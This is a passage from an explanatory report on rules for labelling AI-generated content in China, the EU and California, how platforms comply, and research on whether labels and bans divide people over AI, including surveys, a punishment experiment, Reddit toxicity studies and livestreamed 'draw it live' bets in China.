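Chinese platforms must then look for these signals and add a visible notice. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that the wording depends on the strength of the evidence. Platforms label content as "AI-generated" if this is confirmed, as "possibly AI-generated" if only the user has declared it, and the rest as "suspected". They must also write this category into the file's metadata. A picture should therefore still carry a record when someone moves it to another site, whereas the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested removed most of the original signals.

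The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it. It also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose that it is artificial. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The picture of the woman at the market stall would probably count as a deepfake under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, even though she doesn't exist. A bakery that used the picture in an advertisement would have to disclose that AI made it, but a hobbyist who posted it for fun would not. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this personal exemption could cover a large share of social media users. An influencer who earns money from posts probably can't rely on the exemption.

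The expectation that social networks label their users' deepfakes comes from the Digital Services Act; Article 50 of the AI Act does not require them to. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public security, health and basic rights. Its Article 35 lists "prominent markings" on deceptively realistic generated or manipulated media as one possible measure, together with an easy way for users to declare such content. It covers manipulation by any technique, so it could apply to a photograph doctored by hand.

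A platform can choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but the Commission has made labels hard to avoid in practice. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend clear labels that stay on a post when people reshare it.

California's AB 853, adopted in October 2025, extends an earlier state law on AI transparency. As adopted, the combined law requires AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio from August 2026. From 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data in widely adopted formats, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. From 2028, camera and phone makers must let buyers embed such data in what they record.

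The Californian law does not require ordinary users to declare anything. Hobbyists in California or Germany who posted the market-stall picture on Instagram would have to label it under Meta's rule, but not under these laws. A hobbyist who posted it in China would have a legal duty to declare it.

### China's first year

China's Measures build on rules from 2020, which first required companies and users to put a "prominent" label on AI-made audio and video that wasn't authentic, but didn't define "prominent". From March 2022, platforms that found unlabelled synthetic content had to label it before distributing it further. Rules in force since January 2023 also covered text and images, and introduced the distinction between visible and hidden labels. The main change in 2025 was a compulsory technical standard, which specifies details such as the size of the visible label and how to embed the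 metadata in each type of file.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* covers the ten months after the Measures took effect. Major platforms changed their user agreements and announced how they would comply. Rednote warned that it would restrict the distribution of unlabelled AI-generated posts and could suspend or ban users for repeated or serious violations, a system much like the one Meta later adopted.

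Generator companies also labelled their output, but some charge to leave out the visible label. ByteDance's Dreamina, for example, puts a visible watermark only on pictures and videos made by free users. Article 9 of the Measures permits a company to omit the visible label at a user's request if their agreement explains the user's own duty to label the content and the company keeps a record for at least six months. A paying customer who posts an unmarked picture must therefore still declare it. The hidden metadata must also stay in the file, so a platform should still be able to recognise the picture as AI-generated.

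The exemption has legitimate uses. An artist might willingly disclose AI use in a caption but not want a watermark across the picture. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, offers output without a visible watermark and explains the legal requirements. But when companies charge to remove the watermark, the people most likely to publish unmarked content are those with enough at stake to pay, such as businesses and professional creators. How much companies earn from this is unknown.

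The system then depends heavily on metadata, which people can easily remove. Taking a screenshot removes it, and converting the file to another format or exporting it again from an editing program can too. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks, and free programs on GitHub also remove them. People have removed an AI company's watermark with the company's own watermark-removal service.

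Foreign services create another gap. ByteDance's overseas video generator, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible watermark by default because it doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules. People in China can reach it through a VPN, which disguises their location, and post its videos at home.

When platforms wrongly flag people's own writing or drawings as AI, those people look for ways to avoid the flag, and the same methods help people who did use AI. This makes detection less reliable, which may lead to more mistakes.

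Perhaps the most important weakness is that Chinese law sets no minimum detection rate. The technical standard specifies how a label should look, but not what share of unlabelled AI-generated posts a platform must find or how many human posts it may wrongly flag. The regulator's guidance on detection is vague and non-binding. A platform can therefore show that it has a detection system without showing that the system works well.

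*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* suggests that regulators tolerate partial compliance and use recurring campaigns to keep it within limits. This is an interpretation of their behaviour, not an announced policy. The enforcement totals don't show how much unlabelled content remains, so they can't establish whether this approach works. Nobody seems to have measured the share of AI-generated posts with labels before and after September 2025. The Measures clearly changed companies' rules and products, but it is uncertain how much they changed what people see.

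### Whether platforms follow the law or shape it

In China, platforms announced their new systems after the Measures took effect, which suggests that the law prompted them. The evidence for Meta is more ambiguous. Instagram began labelling AI-generated content in 2024, two years before Article 50 applied. In August 2026, its requirement for creators did not yet cover still images, although Article 35 of the Digital Services Act does. The December rule added them, as one would expect if European law had influenced Meta.

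The rule also began on 2 December, the AI Act's deadline for older generators to start marking their output. But that deadline applies to Meta as a maker of generators, not to Instagram as a platform. Meta said it introduced the rule because users want to know what is AI-made. The shared date could be a coincidence, and pressure from the Oversight Board or annoyed users could explain the rule just as well.

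Meta had also signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content a few days before Article 50 took effect. According to PPC Land, it had spent the previous year outside a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July, about half of them small or recently founded companies. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign, and the code gives them a recognised way to comply.

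Platforms influence the law too, because legislators have left many decisions to them. The Digital Services Act does not specify what a label should look like, which detection methods to use or how to handle wrong labels. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act help somewhat with definitions. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Platforms have set the remaining rules themselves, mostly based on whether a post looks photorealistic. X doesn't require creators to label AI-generated posts.

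A platform's own labelling rule can acquire legal force, because Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms and conditions. The German hobbyist has no duty under the AI Act to label the market-stall picture, but once Instagram's rules require a label, Instagram must enforce them under EU law. This gives cautious platforms a reason to adopt fewer or weaker labelling rules.

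One platform's practice can also raise the standard for others. Under Article 35, the standard for a platform's measures is the current state of the art, so when a method works on one large platform, its competitors can't as easily dismiss it as impossible. Rijsbosch and colleagues use this argument to recommend that platforms show every label directly on the post, as TikTok and X do, and keep provenance data attached to files. California's law may have a similar effect on technical standards. It refers to widely adopted formats, which gives legal weight to whatever the industry has settled on, currently probably C2PA.

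*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that the labels users see on Chinese platforms depend more on business interests than on the Measures. Rednote relies on users feeling that they are talking to other people, so it has a commercial reason to act against automated accounts. A platform that earns money from sheer traffic may prefer to tolerate them. This explanation is plausible but rests mainly on the example of Rednote.

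Regulators could reduce this discretion by setting numerical thresholds. The EU's code of practice mentions error rates and false positives but gives no thresholds for them. Each month, a regulator could upload a few hundred AI-generated files with intact signals, along with some human-made files, and require platforms to label at least 90 per cent of the AI-generated files and almost none of the human-made ones. This test would not cover files whose signals had been removed, and a fair target for those is much harder to set. But platforms labelled only 34 of the 52 uploads with readable signals in September, so even this easy test would require most platforms to improve.

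## Whether separation divides people over AI

Rules that make creators declare their use of AI also make those creators easier to single out. Labels, separate sections and bans might therefore sort people into camps for and against AI. People often call this polarization, but the word can mean divided opinions, hostility between the camps or separate audiences, and each requires different evidence.

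Opinions polarize when more people hold firm views on each side and fewer are in the middle. To detect this, researchers have to ask the same question over several years and look at the full spread of answers.

People can disagree about AI without being hostile to each other. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for favouritism toward one's own group and animosity toward the other, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains. Affective polarization can fall even while opinions polarize. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI writing tools had this effect on political discussion. Measuring hostility therefore requires evidence of how people treat each other.

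Human and AI-generated work can also reach different audiences, even if nobody feels strongly about AI. Total streams can't show whether this is happening. If AI-generated tracks make up 2 per cent of a service's streams, they could be one in fifty of the tracks each listener plays, or 2 per cent of listeners could be playing nothing else. Only records of what each person plays would distinguish the two.

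The little public evidence available suggests that the audiences for AI-generated and human-made music overlap. Wendel reports that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although most of those who switched to Deezer in October 2026 had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track among thousands is very little contact with AI music. Still, many listeners evidently hear both kinds without knowing it. Deezer's planned search filter could separate the audiences more, but people who use it to avoid AI music won't necessarily dislike those who enjoy it.

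### The Deezer and Ipsos surveys

Deezer paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025 and again in 2026. According to Wendel, the first survey questioned adults aged 18 to 65 online, with quotas to match each country's population. The 2025 figure for Americans in the last row is calculated from the reported fall of 17 points.

| Response | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
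| Want labels on fully AI-generated music | 80% | 80% |
| Would filter it out (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |
| Think AI could reduce creativity in music | 64% | 67% |
| Have used AI at least a few times | 72% | 84% |
| Call AI a valuable tool for musicians (Americans) | 54% | 37% |

Labels have about twice as much support as filters, so many people want to know when music is AI-generated without wanting to avoid it. Views also depend on how musicians use AI, and the same person could object to one use and accept another. In 2026, 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement, but 45 per cent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

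The American result is a large change in a year, but it is a change in the average, which doesn't measure polarization. Suppose ten people rate AI from 0 to 10 and all give it a 6. If they all move to 4, the average falls by two points and they still agree. If five instead move to 10 and five to 2, they have split into opposed camps, but the average is still 6.

When agreement fell from 54 to 37 per cent, Americans became slightly less evenly divided about AI as a tool for musicians, because 37 is further than 54 from an even split. The figures don't show how strongly the rest disagreed, or how many had no opinion.

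Attitudes to AI also differ between countries, which does not necessarily mean that people within each country are divided. In Brazil, 61 per cent called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries.

Deezer sells AI detection, so it benefits from evidence that people want labels. Its question about labels also leaves out drawbacks, such as human musicians being wrongly labelled as AI, which makes it easy to agree with. This could inflate the 80 per cent, but it is less likely to explain the American fall if the questions stayed the same.

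### The spread of opinion in independent polls

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that sells no AI products, has asked the same question since 2021. The figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| How Americans feel about AI's growing use in daily life | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 52% | 52% |
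| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 10% | 9% |

The middle group has shrunk, but only the concerned side has grown. If the three answers are scored as −1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation fell from about 0.72 in 2021 to 0.66 in 2026, so by this rough measure Americans' views have moved closer together as people have become more worried.

Age groups have converged too. In 2024, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 20 percentage points higher among those aged 65 and over than among those under 30. By 2026 the gap was 4 points. Republicans and Democrats barely differed in June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to Pew text reposted by prorevnews (2026).

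Art divides people more evenly. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 49 per cent of 5,023 adults said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, and 48 per cent said their view wouldn't change. For a song, the figures were 38 and 58 per cent. The other half of the public is indifferent to AI's role in the painting, since at most 3 or 4 per cent could have said they would like it more.

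Young adults were the most likely to say they would like the painting less, at two thirds of those under 30 compared with 36 per cent of those 65 and over. This conflicts with De Rooij's finding that the bias in experiments was stronger among older people. Attitudes may have changed since those experiments, or people may be poor at predicting how they would react.

People come closer to dividing into two sides when asked about AI's effects on culture. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 32 per cent of Americans thought AI had been good for creative culture and 42 per cent thought it had been bad, including 22 per cent who chose "very negative". In spring 2026, YouGov found that 38 per cent trusted AI at least a fair amount to create original ideas, while 52 per cent trusted it little or not at all. YouGov asked different questions in the two surveys, so the results can't show whether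 the sides are moving apart.

Gender divides views of AI more than party does in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, where 63 per cent of men under 55 viewed AI favourably, compared with 41 per cent of women. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* reports that about two in three Americans want people to make their art, and that such preferences have barely changed as AI-generated content has spread.

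National polls can miss a sharp conflict involving a small group. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey in which 99 per cent of visual artists disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all. The figures depend on which artists answered, but a group this united can be in conflict with AI users even if most of the public has no firm opinion. The University of Rochester describes an analysis of 33,912 Reddit comments from the months after ChatGPT's release, which found technology communities more divided over AI than the general public.

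### Paying to punish AI users

People often think less of someone they believe has used AI. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would also give up money to harm that person.

Some participants first earned a £1 bonus by counting small pictures in five grids. Depending on their group, they had no AI help or could press a button to see an AI model's answer. Another 491 people, broadly representative of the UK, then received 40p each. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy another person's bonus, with each penny spent destroying 5p.

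| What the other person did | Average share of the bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| Had no access to AI | 10% |
| Used AI on one grid | 14% |
| Used AI on three grids | 25% |
| Used AI on all five grids | 36% |

The median was 20 per cent, so the average of 36 per cent partly reflects a minority who destroyed much more. Punishment was also cheap, at about 7p to destroy 36p. But participants gained nothing from it, and they destroyed more as AI use increased.

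The experiment can't show whether people were punishing others for using AI or for earning money without effort, because the task rewarded effort and the button removed it. A group that got the answers from a friend would have helped to distinguish the two. Counting pictures is also very different from making art, and the experiment didn't test whether committed AI users would punish people who refuse to use it.

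Saying they hadn't used AI did little to protect people from losing some of their bonus. Participants destroyed 11.5 per cent of a person's bonus when that person said they hadn't used AI, compared with 9.7 per cent when the experiment had recorded that they hadn't. The difference is small, but it suggests that an artist's "no AI" statement may not fully convince people.

Many people avoid such judgements by hiding their AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) describes this among freelancers, and a respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Social pressure can also lead people to hide bad experiences with AI. A lecturer in the same research wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues were "in love with AI".

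### Reddit communities for and against AI

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of arguments between supporters and opponents of AI. It covers posts made between November 2022 and June 2026 in 21 subreddits for supporting, opposing or debating AI, and in four about AI in general. A language model marked posts as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people from a discussion.

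In the subreddits devoted to the conflict, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in the general ones. Toxic posts in the general subreddits mostly attacked AI systems and companies, while those in the conflict subreddits more often attacked people. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of subreddit | Toxic posts | Share of toxic posts attacking opponents | Attacks on opponents as a share of all posts |
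|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4 subreddits) | 35.6% | 67.2% | 24% |
| Anti-AI (15 subreddits) | 29.1% | 46.5% | 14% |
| Mixed (2 subreddits) | 24.7% | 80.2% (attacks on either side) | 20% |

These communities exist for people who want to argue about AI, so their posts are weak evidence of how most people behave. The figures also cover posts but not the replies to them, and the language model made mistakes. In a sample that people checked, 73 per cent of the posts it marked as toxic were toxic, and it found 79 per cent of the toxic posts. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, which remained after the researchers corrected for them.

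The conflict has grown much faster in volume than in toxicity. After the researchers removed deleted and very short posts, the 21 subreddits had 124 posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share rose from 24 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2024, then stayed roughly level. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, posts more than doubled but the toxic share barely changed.

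Some users turn platform tools against their opponents. Zhang and colleagues found an anti-AI user reporting AI-generated images as spam and a pro-AI user calling for coordinated voting. One anti-AI subreddit used bots to ban pro-AI users, and its moderators did so by hand when the bots broke down. In 2026, a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why their subreddit didn't have a similar bot.

### Human artists under suspicion

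This hostility can also hurt artists who don't use AI. *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of comments that call Revoy's handmade comics and pictures AI-generated, even though he publishes time-lapse recordings of his work. He has posted art online for more than 20 years and says that AI companies trained on it without his consent. If their generators learned to imitate artists like him, viewers may now mistake those artists' own work for AI output.

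People may also call writing AI-generated just as an insult. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found reviewers applying the label to two books that could not contain text from a language model, apparently to mean that the writing was generic or repetitive. The study suggests that a platform should give more weight to a suspicion when several readers reach it independently.

Suspicion may fall more heavily on some people than others. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* reports that accusations of AI use have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors, and that newcomers without a recognisable style are at greater risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor and an autistic student, both falsely accused. Two cases can't show how much more often this happens to autistic people, but they suggest that unusual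 or very regular writing can count against an innocent person.

In China, a platform's label can lead to an accusation that an artist used AI. Rednote flagged a commissioned picture posted by the illustrator Shuixing as possibly containing AI. On 29 October 2025, Shuixing and another illustrator livestreamed themselves drawing to settle a bet about it. Shuixing finished a full illustration, but the accuser remained unconvinced and the dispute faded without a result, according to Qian's *Prove You're Human*.

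These bets are called AI duidu. For *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), Shen, Carrera and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had been accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. The artist and accuser usually each give an intermediary two or three times the price of a commission. The accuser then chooses a subject similar to the disputed picture for the artist to draw on a livestream, often revealing it only once the stream has begun so that the artist can't prepare an AI version. Afterwards, recognised artists and experienced buyers vote on whether AI made the original.

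The livestream tests whether an artist could have made the disputed picture, but it does not show whether they did. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, and nerves or tiredness can cause an honest artist to fail. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Another thought she would win by finishing the drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that the vote decided the outcome.

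The interviewees described taking part in these bets 20 times, though some may have described the same bet. Accusers won ten, artists won none, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress. These results don't show that all the accusations were correct. One interviewee thought that people rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems, and Shen and colleagues managed to interview only three accused artists.

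People may treat an artist's refusal to take part in a bet as an admission of guilt. Artists who lose can be blacklisted and lose commissions or their certification on a sales platform. One accused artist, whose bet never went ahead, reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Shen and colleagues found few ways for a wrongly accused artist to recover their reputation.

Most interviewees still valued the practice, mainly as a deterrent. They saw no better alternative, because the platforms couldn't reliably identify AI-generated pictures, and recordings of the drawing process had become easy to fake. In this case, a label reading only "may contain AI" leaves the hardest part of the decision to the crowd.

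### Separation as a source of hostility

One theory is that separation turns AI users into outsiders. A label or a separate section identifies them, and other people give their work fewer likes, pay less for it or abuse them. Some AI users then hide their AI use, and some leave for sites of their own. People who oppose AI then rarely meet an AI user they respect, so they judge all AI users by the worst examples.

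The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, including the disclosure penalty and the punishment experiment. There is also some evidence that people hide their AI use. In *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), most of the novice artists interviewed had experimented with AI privately but didn't show the results to their peers. An artist could therefore have several friends who use AI and believe that none of them do.

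The last step relies on research about other groups. In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when people meet as equals and work toward a common goal. A 2006 review of more than 500 studies by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp found that it usually does.

Recent experiments have used AI to simulate contact between American political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that this contact reduced hostility. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of the other party. When it unexpectedly agreed with them, their hostility fell by about five points, but their opinions on the issue didn't change.

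Contact can also backfire. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites an experiment that paid Twitter users to follow an account sharing messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed it became more conservative, which suggests that reading opponents' posts has a different effect from talking with them.

People can see AI-generated pictures on a platform without having any contact with the people who made them. An illustrator whose search results fill with hastily made AI images learns nothing about an artist who spent a week combining AI with drawing, and may become angrier. Removing those images from the main ranking might therefore reduce hostility without preventing any useful contact.

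Labels and bans could have opposite effects on how divided people are over AI. If a respected painter labels a picture as AI-assisted and explains how she made it, opponents of AI encounter a user who doesn't fit their expectations. A ban prevents this, or gives her a reason to hide her use of AI. But a label that reads only "AI" may just expose her to hostility.

### Separation as a way to keep the peace

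The opposing theory is that people fight over AI because they have to share a space, and would fight less if each group had its own. The small art site Side 7 gave this as a reason for its AI ban in December 2022. Diggit Magazine's *DeviantArt and AI* says Side 7 wanted to stay out of polarized debates. Some subreddits forbid members to debate whether AI art is art, according to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*.

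The Twin Peaks subreddit shows how a space shared by AI and human art can fail. After its moderators decided to allow AI art, angry fans flooded it with AI-generated posts in protest. 404 Media's *Pissed Off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop* reports that the moderators gave in, banned AI art and removed the protest posts. The ban ended that protest. Because the hostility came before the ban, finding more hostility in places with bans wouldn't show that the bans had caused it.

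*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) compared subreddits that banned AI with those that had no rule about it. Comments accusing people of using AI became more negative over time, especially in subreddits without a rule. A clear rule may reduce arguments because members can report a post instead of fighting about it. But subreddits with rules may also have more active moderators, who delete abusive comments on any subject.

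Milder measures don't always prevent conflict. When DeviantArt began requiring labels in 2023, a headline carried by RightsTech described a "vicious debate" among its artists and users. Having a separate space doesn't stop people from attacking those outside it either, as the pro-AI subreddits show.

### Predictions that researchers have tested

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed subreddits, and the mixed ones had the lowest rate. If separate spaces reduce hostility, the one-sided subreddits should have been less toxic than the mixed ones. However, the comparison included only two mixed subreddits, so it could easily have missed a real difference. People also choose which communities to join, so those in the mixed ones may enjoy debate more.

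If familiarity reduces hostility, people who know AI well should be more tolerant of its users. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of language models increased their punishment less steeply as the other person's AI use rose. This fits the prediction, but it could also be because people who disapprove of AI are less likely to use it. By contrast, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more while their views of it worsen, a pattern also seen in Deezer's surveys. Neither result measures the effect of contact with other people who use AI.

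None of these studies tests whether labeling, separating or banning AI-generated content on a platform changes how others treat the people who make it. Reddit would be a good place to test this. The rule collections by Lloyd and colleagues imply that roughly 200 or more of the largest subreddits adopted an AI rule between July 2023 and November 2024. Researchers could measure abuse of AI users in those subreddits before and after the rule, and compare the change with that in similar subreddits without one.

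To test whether rules on AI content reduce hostility, researchers would have to compare each community that adopted a rule with one that had recently had a similar fight but adopted none. Moderators often write a rule after a fight, when hostility would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers would also have to follow the same users into other subreddits. If members stopped insulting AI users in an art community but began doing so in r/antiai, the ban would have moved the hostility without reducing it.
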